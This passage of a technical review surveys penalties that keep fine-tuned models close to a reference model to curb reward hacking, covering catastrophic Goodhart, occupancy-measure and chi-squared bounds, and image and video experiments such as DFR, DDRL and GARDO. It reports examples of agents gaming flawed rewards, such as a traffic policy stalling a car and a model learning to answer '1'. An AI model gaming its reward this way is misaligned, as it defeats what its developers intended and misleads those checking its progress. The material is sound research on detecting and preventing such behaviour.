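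The paper's remedy removes both the reward and the penalty from the answer tokens. Accuracy then stayed close to that of a model trained with correct answers. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the usual reward signal also kept training stable, but half caused a gradual decline and three quarters caused a rapid collapse. Since the remedy removes the penalty from the tokens that had drifted most, it works by changing where the reward acts rather than by strengthening the anchor. Starting from a more capable model with 14 billion parameters only delayed the problem. Its accuracy under majority voting rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

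### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, even with a less crude reward than a majority vote, whether a small divergence is safe depends on how often the reward makes extreme errors. The reward is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a threshold $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ rises, meaning that $e^{st}\,\Pr(X>t)$ grows without limit for every $s>0$.

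Their theorem assumes that the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average. Then, for any target reward and any divergence above zero, however small, some model exceeds the target while staying within that divergence. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and let the model produce responses with rewards above $t$ with probability $c/t$. These responses alone contribute at least $c$ to the average reward. If the reference model produces them with probability $q(t)$, the divergence is roughly

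$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, we can choose the threshold to make $\ln(1/q(t))$ as small a fraction of $t$ as we like, and the divergence then shrinks towards zero. The table shows this calculation for $c=10$, with one heavy tail and one light, exponential tail.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | Divergence if $q(t)=1/t^3$ | Divergence if $q(t)=e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
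| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

The construction carries over to language models, with whole responses as the outcomes, because the reward depends only on the finished text.

If the true value $V$ has a light tail, a divergence close to zero can hardly change its average. The reward then rises without limit while the responses become no more valuable than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But they also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

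The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed $\beta$, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the average reward is high, a model held to such a target can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and its other responses worse than by improving its ordinary responses.

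A reward with an upper limit can't have a heavy upper tail, so limiting the reward prevents this particular failure. Other kinds of reward hacking are still possible. A model rewarded by majority vote learned to answer "1", even though each response could earn only 0 points or 1 point.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by sampling scores from two small open ones. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which would mean light tails, though one set of scores for random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that used the best sequence they found in 1% of its responses would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. So the exploit in the theorem, a large gain in reward for a small divergence, does not seem to be available for these reward models. But the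 scores combine true value with error, so the test measures the tail of the error only indirectly.

### When the reference model is only an imitation

A reference model may be an unreliable standard. Developers might like to keep a model close to what a trusted person would do, but their reference is a network that learned to predict people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies this problem for an idealised predictor, a Bayesian imitator. The imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves, weighting each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data.

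The weakness arises because the imitator averages over hypotheses. If hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $w$, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least $w$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives it. A model that acts entirely according to $\nu$ therefore diverges from the imitator by at most $\ln(1/w)$, however long it continues.

One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally in every situation the data cover, but would pursue the reward by any means in some new situation. No observation counts against it. If its weight is one in a million, a model can act on it indefinitely once the new situation arises, with a total divergence of at most 13.8 nats. A faint change of style at 0.01 nats per token would reach the same total after about 1,400 tokens.

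The result holds only if the harmful hypothesis keeps a weight that is not too small, and a complicated hypothesis may start with a tiny one. Neural networks also only approximate Bayesian averaging, so the bound may not hold for a real language model. Even in such a model, data about familiar situations may leave the reference model's probabilities in unfamiliar ones almost unconstrained.

The paper proposes using a pessimistic imitator as the reference instead. Roughly, it gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the standard for "sufficiently plausible" is low enough, this anchor is at least as strict as an anchor to the trusted person. The paper sums up the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do."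 The drawback is that plausible hypotheses may differ so much that the anchor permits little. In the extreme case, the imitator gives every action zero probability, and every policy has an infinite divergence from it.

### Limiting actions and limiting outcomes

All these penalties compare what two models would do in the same situation, but a small difference in actions can lead to very different situations later. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an AI policy that controls insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but training uses a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy chooses doses much as its reference does, but slightly favors giving less. Over time, these small reductions leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

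Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that it actually brings about:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big].$$

Here $s$ is a state, such as a glucose level, $a$ is an action, and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. A policy's total discounted reward, suitably scaled, is the average reward over its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same true reward, whatever that reward is.

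They also prove that penalties on action distributions cannot give a general guarantee. For a large family of such penalties, and for any fixed way of scaling them, there is a task in which some policy raises the penalised objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. A process starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one. The reference policy has a 1% chance of making this move at each step, and the new policy has a 2% chance. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted share of time in the good state falls from 50% to 34%. Yet the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 0.004 nats per step in the good state and zero in the bad one, which averages 0.0013 nats per step. The divergence between their shares of time in each state is 0.057 nats.

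Much of this contrast comes from averaging. If the penalty sums the discounted action divergences instead, the total is 0.13 nats, which exceeds the occupancy divergence of 0.057. An occupancy measure is a coarse description of a whole run, so by the chain rule its KL divergence can never exceed the summed divergence of the actions. An occupancy penalty does, however, rank policies differently. It penalizes new actions only lightly if they lead to familiar situations, and penalizes small changes relatively more if they build up into unfamiliar ones.

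In ordinary text generation, if the state is the text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL penalty is then the same whether it uses the summed action divergence or the divergence between occupancy measures. They expect the two to differ when language models use tools or hold long conversations, but this can happen only if the state is defined so that different histories can count as the same outcome, such as the final contents of a database. If the state is the full transcript, the two remain equal.

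### A guarantee based on chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\Big],$$

where "base" denotes the reference policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas chi-squared averages the ratio itself, so it rises much faster when a policy often visits situations that the reference rarely reached.

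Their theorem starts from a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is $r$, measured over the situations that the reference policy visits. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the new policy visits only situations that the reference sometimes visits, then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\Big).$$

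The proof splits the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy measure can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Therefore, at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain can come from the remainder, and the rest must reflect the true reward.

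With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, for example, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 reduces that guarantee to 0.07. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a task where a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain is not positive for any policy.

Chi-squared divergence also blocks the construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart* if the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 100 million. Keeping KL divergence but applying it to occupancy measures would not be enough, since Kwa and colleagues point out that their objection applies there too.

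### Five tasks with a stand-in for the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on five tasks. Each had a reference policy, a flawed proxy reward for training and a separate true reward for evaluation.

| Task | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Short average commute | High average speed |
| Pandemic restrictions | Includes the political cost of decisions | Omits that cost |
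| Insulin dosing | Low health risk for the patient | Emphasises the cost of insulin |
| Chatbot responses | Score from a large reward model | Score from a much smaller reward model |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Number of watered tomatoes | Also pays for standing where all tomatoes look watered |

In the traffic task, a policy trained on the proxy without any penalty stopped its car on the slip road. Cars on the motorway then kept moving fast, while those behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

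Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in tasks of this size, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish situations the new policy produces from those the reference produces. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the probability ratio, and they use this estimate to reduce the reward for situations the reference rarely reached.

The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. The occupancy columns compare states and actions together.

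| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action $\chi^2$ | Occupancy KL | Occupancy $\chi^2$ | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |
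| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage that unpenalised training caused. Occupancy penalties had the largest advantage over action penalties in the insulin task, where action penalties did not improve on the reference policy and the best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone did best, but its result of −10.24 was only about a fifth of the way from the reference policy's result to that of the policy trained on the true reward.

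The chatbot task has no occupancy results because the two kinds of penalty coincide there. Chi-squared's median score was only slightly better than KL's, but its runs were more consistent. When another language model compared the responses with the reference model's, the worst of the five chi-squared runs won 52% of comparisons, while the worst KL run won 12%.

When the true reward is known, researchers can measure reward hacking directly instead of inferring it from the proxy the policy has learned to exploit. They can also use the true reward to choose the penalty weight, but a developer would lack that information. In the insulin task, the policy trained with the chi-squared occupancy penalty scored about −47.5 at the best weight, −113.3 at five times that weight and −127.0 at a tenth of it. The last two scores are worse than that of the unchanged reference policy. The theorem gives a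 formula for the weight, but the formula requires the proxy's correlation with the true reward.

These experiments also don't show how often reward hacking occurs elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings to produce reward hacking when no penalty was applied, because otherwise they could not have compared the remedies. The chatbot's "true" reward is also just a larger reward model, and they did not train on it directly because enough optimisation could exploit it too.

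### When no penalty weight selects the desired policy

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ask whether an occupancy penalty could select the right policy even with a perfectly chosen weight. For each of four small grid tasks, they compare three policies: a safe reference policy, a hacking policy trained on the flawed reward, and a desired policy trained on the true reward. They score each policy by the flawed reward it earns minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from the safe policy, and check whether any positive $\lambda$ gives the desired policy the highest score.

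Write $J_S$, $J_D$ and $J_H$ for the flawed rewards of the safe, desired and hacking policies, and $D_D$ and $D_H$ for the divergences of the desired and hacking policies from the safe one. If the hacking policy is further away than the desired one, a suitable weight must satisfy

$$\frac{J_H-J_D}{D_H-D_D}\;<\;\lambda\;<\;\frac{J_D-J_S}{D_D}.$$

A weight below this range lets the hacking policy win, and a weight above it lets the safe policy win. (The paper prints the condition on the left with its sign reversed, though the inequality from which it follows is correct.)

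Suppose the safe policy earns a reward of 10 at zero divergence, the desired policy earns 12 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy earns 20 at a divergence of 3. The penalty weight would have to be above 8 for the desired policy to beat hacking and below 1 for it to beat the safe policy, which is impossible. If the hacking policy were at a divergence of 12 instead, any weight between 0.8 and 1 would work. The penalty can succeed only if hacking requires enough extra divergence to offset its extra reward at a weight that still favors the desired policy over the safe one.

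The table gives the percentage of runs, out of ten, in which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues turned the learned action values into policies in two ways. A "soft" policy chooses higher-valued actions more often, and a "mostly greedy" policy takes the highest-valued action except for occasional random moves.

| Policy and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
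|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, no run had a suitable weight. A difference in reference policies may explain why the chi-squared occupancy penalty nevertheless succeeded on tomatoes in *Correlated Proxies*. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy there on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so it was already close to the desired behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues trained theirs in a version of the task without the opportunity to hack, and what it learned transferred only imperfectly to the full task. An occupancy penalty is more likely to help when the desired policy is a modest improvement on the reference than when it requires substantially new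 behaviour.

The grid test is also stricter than a developer might need. It ranks three fixed policies without training any with the penalty. Such training might find a fourth policy that improves on the safe one without hacking, even if it falls short of the desired one. The zeros in the table therefore show that the penalised objective would not pick the desired policy from these three, but they don't measure how much safe improvement it would permit.

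Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experience instead of anchoring its policy. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. Across the four grid tasks and three simulated robots, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. For the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

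The filter needs initial data free of hacking, and may owe much of its success to them. Freezing the reward estimate after the initial training, with no filter, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The tomato task also required a model of the world that the misleading observations could not affect. If the initial reward estimate already assigns high reward to the unwanted behaviour, the filter will let it through, as with a boat-racing agent that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course.

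## Image experiments on anchoring each step or the finished image

Researchers have tested both kinds of anchor on image generators, usually by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, on a reward that a program can compute. One common reward, GenEval, uses an object detector to check that each picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. Another uses text recognition to count the character edits needed to correct the text in the picture, divides that count by the number of characters requested, and subtracts the result from one. The original model scores 0.63 on GenEval and about 0.59 on text. Neither reward measures whether a picture looks natural or whether several pictures for the same prompt differ, so fine-tuning can make pictures less natural and less varied without lowering the reward.

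For each training prompt, the model generates a group of pictures, often 24. Each picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and its sign determines whether training makes that picture more or less likely. Some methods, such as Flow-GRPO, adjust each denoising step that led to the picture. Faster methods, such as RAM, add fresh noise to the finished picture and train the network to denoise towards pictures with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. Both kinds of method usually use a velocity anchor to keep the network's predictions close to the original model's.

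### Measuring drift and diversity

Passaro and colleagues measure drift and diversity on 64 pictures per prompt. For drift, they pass pictures from the fine-tuned and original models through an image-recognition network and compute the Fréchet distance between the two sets of features. For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The general formula also accounts for correlations between features. The usual Fréchet inception distance compares generated pictures with real ones, but here the comparison is with the original model's pictures, so faults that model already had don't count as drift. Because each prompt has only 64 pictures, the values are much larger than usual and can only be compared with one another.

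For diversity, they use DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. It turns each picture $x$ into a list of features $z(x)$, scaled to length one. Diversity is then the average dissimilarity between two pictures drawn for the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{Div}=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[1-z(x)\cdot z(x')\big].$$

A model that always draws the same picture scores zero. The original model scores 0.302 on the GenEval test prompts.

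### Turning a penalty on finished images into a reward

The method that Passaro and colleagues propose, Distributional Functional Rewards or DFR, starts with a penalty $\mathcal{R}(p)$ on the distribution $p$ of finished images. Training needs a score for each picture, so they ask how quickly the penalty would rise if the model produced picture $x$ slightly more often and everything else slightly less often. The negative of that rate becomes an extra reward:

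$$r_{\text{eff}}(x;p)=r(x)+\lambda\,r_{\mathcal{R}}(x;p),\qquad r_{\mathcal{R}}(x;p)=-\frac{\delta\mathcal{R}}{\delta p}(p,x).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra reward depends on what else the model currently produces, so training has to keep recomputing it from new groups of pictures. Because the extra reward is just a number for each picture, it also works with rewards that provide no gradient, such as text recognition.

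Their main version uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares two distributions through the distances between their samples. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\|x-x'\|^{b}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\|x-y\|^{b}.$$

The first term pushes the model's pictures apart, which discourages collapse. The second pulls them towards the original model's pictures. Passaro and colleagues set $b$ to 1.75 and measure distances between latents, the compressed representations that Stable Diffusion generates and then decodes into pixels. They estimate the second term from eight pictures that the original model generates for each prompt.

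Suppose the original model draws a zebra facing left half the time and facing right half the time, and left-facing and right-facing pictures are 1 unit apart. A fine-tuned version draws it facing left 90% of the time. A left-facing picture is on average 0.1 from the fine-tuned model's pictures and 0.5 from the original's, so its extra reward is 0.1 − 0.5, or −0.4. A right-facing picture's extra reward is 0.9 − 0.5, or +0.4. Both extra rewards shrink to zero as the fine-tuned model returns to an even split.

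The MMD penalty does little to discourage a new kind of picture while it is rare. In the same calculation, suppose 1% of the fine-tuned model's pictures are cartoons, which the original never drew, and the rest are split evenly between the two kinds of zebra, as before. If the cartoons are 3 units from both kinds, that distance counts as $3^{1.75}$, or 6.8, and their extra reward is only −0.07, against +0.06 for the zebras. If cartoons made up half the pictures, the figures would be −3.4 and +3.2. The reverse KL divergence, by contrast, would be infinite if the fine-tuned model could produce any picture that the original never could.

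Passaro and colleagues test two other versions. One penalises the Fréchet distance from the original model's features. The other rewards each picture for differing from the rest of its group, as measured by DreamSim. It encourages variety rather than acting as an anchor, because it doesn't refer to the original model.

### Results at equal reward

Drift tends to grow as the reward rises, so a method can appear to drift less only because it has learned less. Passaro and colleagues therefore compare models at the same reward. They train every configuration with three random seeds and, for each seed, evaluate the first saved version that reaches a chosen score. A configuration counts as successful only if all three seeds reach that score. They also try several strengths of the velocity anchor to test whether DFR improves on a well-tuned one.

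All three versions of DFR keep the velocity anchor, so the experiment tests whether adding a penalty on finished images helps when there is already a penalty on denoising steps. It doesn't test whether the first penalty could replace the second. The table gives results at a score of 0.96 on each task, and its second row uses the best velocity anchor that reached that score.

| Penalty | GenEval: drift | GenEval: diversity | Text: drift | Text: diversity |
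|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| Velocity anchor alone | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

On GenEval, adding a penalty to the velocity anchor reduced drift from about 120 to between 111 and 114 and raised diversity from 0.174 to between 0.193 and 0.225. The fine-tuned models still lost much of the original diversity, 42% with the velocity anchor alone and 25% to 36% with an added penalty. Diversity also fell on DrawBench, a set of general prompts not used in training, from 0.274 for the original model to 0.213 with the velocity anchor alone and 0.221 to 0.240 with DFR.

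The ideal solution to the penalised objective would keep pictures with equal reward in their original proportions, and many different pictures can satisfy a GenEval prompt. Removing the incorrect pictures would reduce variety somewhat, but a drop this large suggests that training falls well short of that solution.

The DreamSim version had the highest diversity partly because it was trained on a measure similar to the one used to evaluate it. DreamSim contains several networks, and Passaro and colleagues used one for training and another to measure diversity. The MMD version uses no pretrained recognition network, so its diversity gain is cleaner evidence, though the gain is smaller.

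The advantage in drift depends on the target score. Only one strength of the velocity anchor reached 0.96 on GenEval with all three seeds. At 0.95, a stronger anchor also succeeded, and its drift of 113 differed from DFR's 111 to 115 by no more than the variation between seeds. The stronger anchor's diversity was lower, at 0.184 compared with 0.199 to 0.218 for DFR. Strengthening the velocity anchor further did not help. On GenEval, every seed peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then got worse, and on the text task the strongest anchor never scored above 0.923. DFR added 3% to 9% to the time per training step.

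### When the reference model is unreliable

A velocity anchor can also appear to be working while the output visibly deteriorates, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues found in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025). They fine-tuned Cosmos2.5, a video generator, to raise scores from reward models. In one run with an anchor ten times as strong as in their main comparison, the reverse KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but later videos developed unrealistic noise textures.

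Ye and colleagues blame the samples on which the anchor compares the two models. Reverse KL uses partly denoised videos that the fine-tuned model produces. As training moves these videos away from the reference model's training data, the reference model has to predict a denoising direction for inputs it has hardly learned to handle. Its predictions may be arbitrary, so matching them no longer keeps a video realistic. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large change by the last step.

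The noise textures fit this diagnosis but don't prove it, because Ye and colleagues did not measure the reference model's errors on those videos. A stable divergence may also be too large, because even with a perfect reference, the penalised objective favours an artefact if its reward is high enough.

As a remedy, DDRL anchors the model with forward KL, which averages over real data or over samples the reference model generated beforehand. Up to a constant, this is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, so the reference model can supply examples, but DDRL never evaluates it on unfamiliar videos.

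Simply replacing reverse KL with forward KL would change the solution of the objective. To keep the familiar one, Ye and colleagues transform the reward and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r(x)-Z}{\beta}\Big)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p),$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the solution's probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{ref}}(x)/p(x)=\exp(-(r(x)-Z)/\beta)$, so $p(x)$ is again the reference probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward.

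But the experiment code leaves out this transformation, so the proof doesn't describe it exactly. With an untransformed reward, the same calculation gives $p(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)/(\mu-r(x)/\beta)$, where the constant $\mu$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Every output of the reference model keeps some probability under either formula, but the formulas favour high rewards to different degrees.

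As in the essay-feedback example, forward KL rises only slightly when a model starts producing new kinds of output. If 10% of a model's videos are of a kind the reference never produced and the rest keep their old proportions, the forward KL is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, however strange the new videos are.

Ye and colleagues tested DDRL on models with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, using two rewards and generating videos from text alone or from text and a starting image. Fifteen people, about half of whom had co-written the paper, compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred DDRL to the original model and to both competing methods in all 24 comparisons, by margins of 3 to 23 percentage points. When the smaller model generated videos from text, DDRL raised the average reward from 0.408 to 0.604. DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, raised it to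 0.715, but voters preferred DDRL's videos by 10.5 percentage points. Training with DanceGRPO raised the scores for visual and motion quality, but the videos followed their prompts less closely.

A smaller experiment on Stable Diffusion's text task compares the two directions of KL more directly, because the data for forward KL came from the original model. Flow-GRPO, with its velocity anchor, scored 0.845 and DDRL scored 0.823, but voters favoured DDRL's pictures by 22 points because Flow-GRPO tended to produce simplified pictures dominated by a large caption. The methods also used different learning rates and samplers, so KL direction may not explain the whole difference.

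Ye and colleagues suggest monitoring the ordinary diffusion loss to detect reward hacking. In their experience, when the loss rose by more than 10%, most of a model's outputs had been hacked.

### Penalising only suspicious rewards

The anchors so far apply to every sample, including those whose reward is justified. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose reward looks least trustworthy. It ranks each picture within its batch by the training reward and by two other scores: Aesthetic, which predicts visual appeal, and ImageReward, which predicts human preference. The reward's uncertainty is the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on the other two scores. For example, a picture that beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 30% and 20% on the other scores has an uncertainty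 of 0.70.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model at least every 100 training steps, and sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. It multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, so an exact duplicate gains nothing from a high reward. The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is another predictor of human preference. Diversity is an average pairwise distance, on a different scale from DreamSim's.

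| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No anchor | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Anchor on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| Selective anchor with resets | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| The same with the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

With the selective anchor, the model learned as much as it did with no anchor and preserved more quality and variety. Anchoring every picture preserved still more of both, but that model learned much less. The models were compared after the same number of training steps rather than at equal reward.

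The table can't show whether selection itself was responsible. The selective anchor's coefficient was 0.04 on about a tenth of the pictures, or about 0.004 averaged across all of them, while the universal anchor's was 0.01. A universal anchor with a coefficient of 0.004 might have performed similarly. The rise in diversity above the original model's should also be interpreted cautiously, because He and colleagues use the same recognition network, DINOv3, to compute both the bonus and the final measurement.

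In a separate test, models were trained to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. The rate was 9% with a universal anchor of 0.04, 28% with no anchor, and 38% with GARDO. An anchor strong enough to limit hacking can also prevent a model from learning a useful ability its reference lacks.

Each time GARDO replaces the reference, the penalty stops counting the drift up to that point. GARDO makes about 20 or more replacements over 2,000 steps, so a model that moves steadily in one direction is never penalized for the total distance. Another limitation is that the selective penalty catches an exploit only if the exploit gets low scores on the two auxiliary measures.

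### Anchoring to a guided model

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, keep the original model as a fixed anchor but apply classifier-free guidance to its predictions. Image generators normally use this technique, in which the network predicts one direction with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Fast training methods often skip guidance, but a velocity anchor to the unguided model would pull the new model towards much worse pictures than people usually see from the original.

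Their method also deals with the constant $Z$ in the solution of the penalised objective. If $p^*$ is that solution, then for a prompt $c$

$$r(c,x)=\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)}+\beta\ln Z(c).$$

The last term is the same for every picture with the same prompt, so subtracting the group average from both sides removes it. Training then matches the centred rewards to the centred log-ratios. It estimates the log-ratios from how much better the current model denoises each picture than a reference model does. The reference is a slowly updated copy of the current model, and a separate term anchors the current model to the original.

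Zhu and colleagues multiply the strength of that anchor by the picture's reward, so it has no effect on a picture with zero reward and its full effect on a fully successful one. GARDO, by contrast, would not anchor a successful picture if the other scorers also rated it highly.

On GenEval the method reached 0.93 and slightly improved several general scores. PickScore, which predicts human preference, rose from 22.34 to 22.48. On the text task the method reached 0.92 and left ImageReward unchanged at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, another fast method, saw its ImageReward fall to −0.81, but it reached a higher text score of 0.97, so the two are not compared at equal reward. Flow-GRPO with its velocity anchor also reached 0.92 on text and had an ImageReward of 0.95, so the new method's main advantage over it was faster training. Mild guidance during image generation raised the new method's ImageReward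 to 0.97.

In an additional experiment, the reference was a copy of the model that followed training too closely. The text reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the pictures collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

### What the measurements miss

Scores for single pictures cannot detect collapse, because a good picture gets the same score whether the model draws it once or every time. In the first 30 steps of a run with a weak velocity anchor, Passaro and colleagues saw ImageReward rise from 0.84 to 1.12 while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. When He and colleagues applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, HPSv3 also rose, from 9.70 to 12.17, while diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6. Ye and colleagues cite high single-picture scores as evidence that DDRL preserves diversity, but showing that requires comparing pictures with each other.

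A different weakness of average distances is that they can miss a loss of variety. A model that alternated between two pictures for each prompt would match the original's DreamSim diversity of 0.302 if those pictures were 0.604 apart. The Fréchet distance would probably reveal this change, but it compares only the averages, spreads and correlations of features, so distributions that differ in other ways can have a distance of zero.

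Both measurements may miss fine artefacts if the recognition network's features hardly respond to them. Hong, Kao and colleagues provide indirect evidence in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token, on several rewards and found duplicated limbs, distorted objects and similar faults under all of them. They also collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with such faults and one without, and checked which picture common scorers rated higher. With ties counted as half, ImageReward scored the clean picture higher in 68% of pairs, HPS (an earlier version of HPSv3) in 53%, and Aesthetic in only 42%. GARDO relies on ImageReward and Aesthetic to identify suspicious pictures, so it may miss many such faults.

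Hong and colleagues tested scorers, not distances between sets of pictures, so their result makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that the Fréchet and DreamSim measurements have the same blind spot. A penalty built from such a distance would share its blind spots. The MMD version doesn't use a recognition network, but it compares whole pictures, and a malformed hand that fills 1% of a picture changes only about 1% of the numbers that determine the distance.

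## Image experiments on treating early and late denoising steps differently

Most image anchors apply to every denoising step, although early and late steps determine different features of an image. A developer could preserve the subject and layout while the model learns new textures, or do the reverse. Researchers have built methods of both kinds and disagree about whether coarse or fine features need protecting.

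### Which steps settle which features

To find out which features of a picture are determined at a given noise level, researchers add noise to the picture up to that level, let the model denoise it, and compare the result with the original. The 2020 paper that introduced DDPM did this with faces and reported that adding a little noise changes only fine details, while adding a lot preserves only large-scale features.

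In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) showed that adding noise to a picture and then removing it can change the picture's class while preserving some of its details. They used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and compared the new pictures with the originals using an image-recognition network. The network's early layers respond to local details, and its final outputs reflect the class. Small amounts of noise changed only local details. About halfway through the noising process, the similarity of the final outputs dropped sharply because the new pictures belonged to other classes. The similarity of the early layers fell gradually, and beyond the transition it was higher than that of the later layers. For example, a new picture of a jaguar kept the paws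 and ears of the original dog, and a sofa's armrests kept the shape of the original car's headlights.

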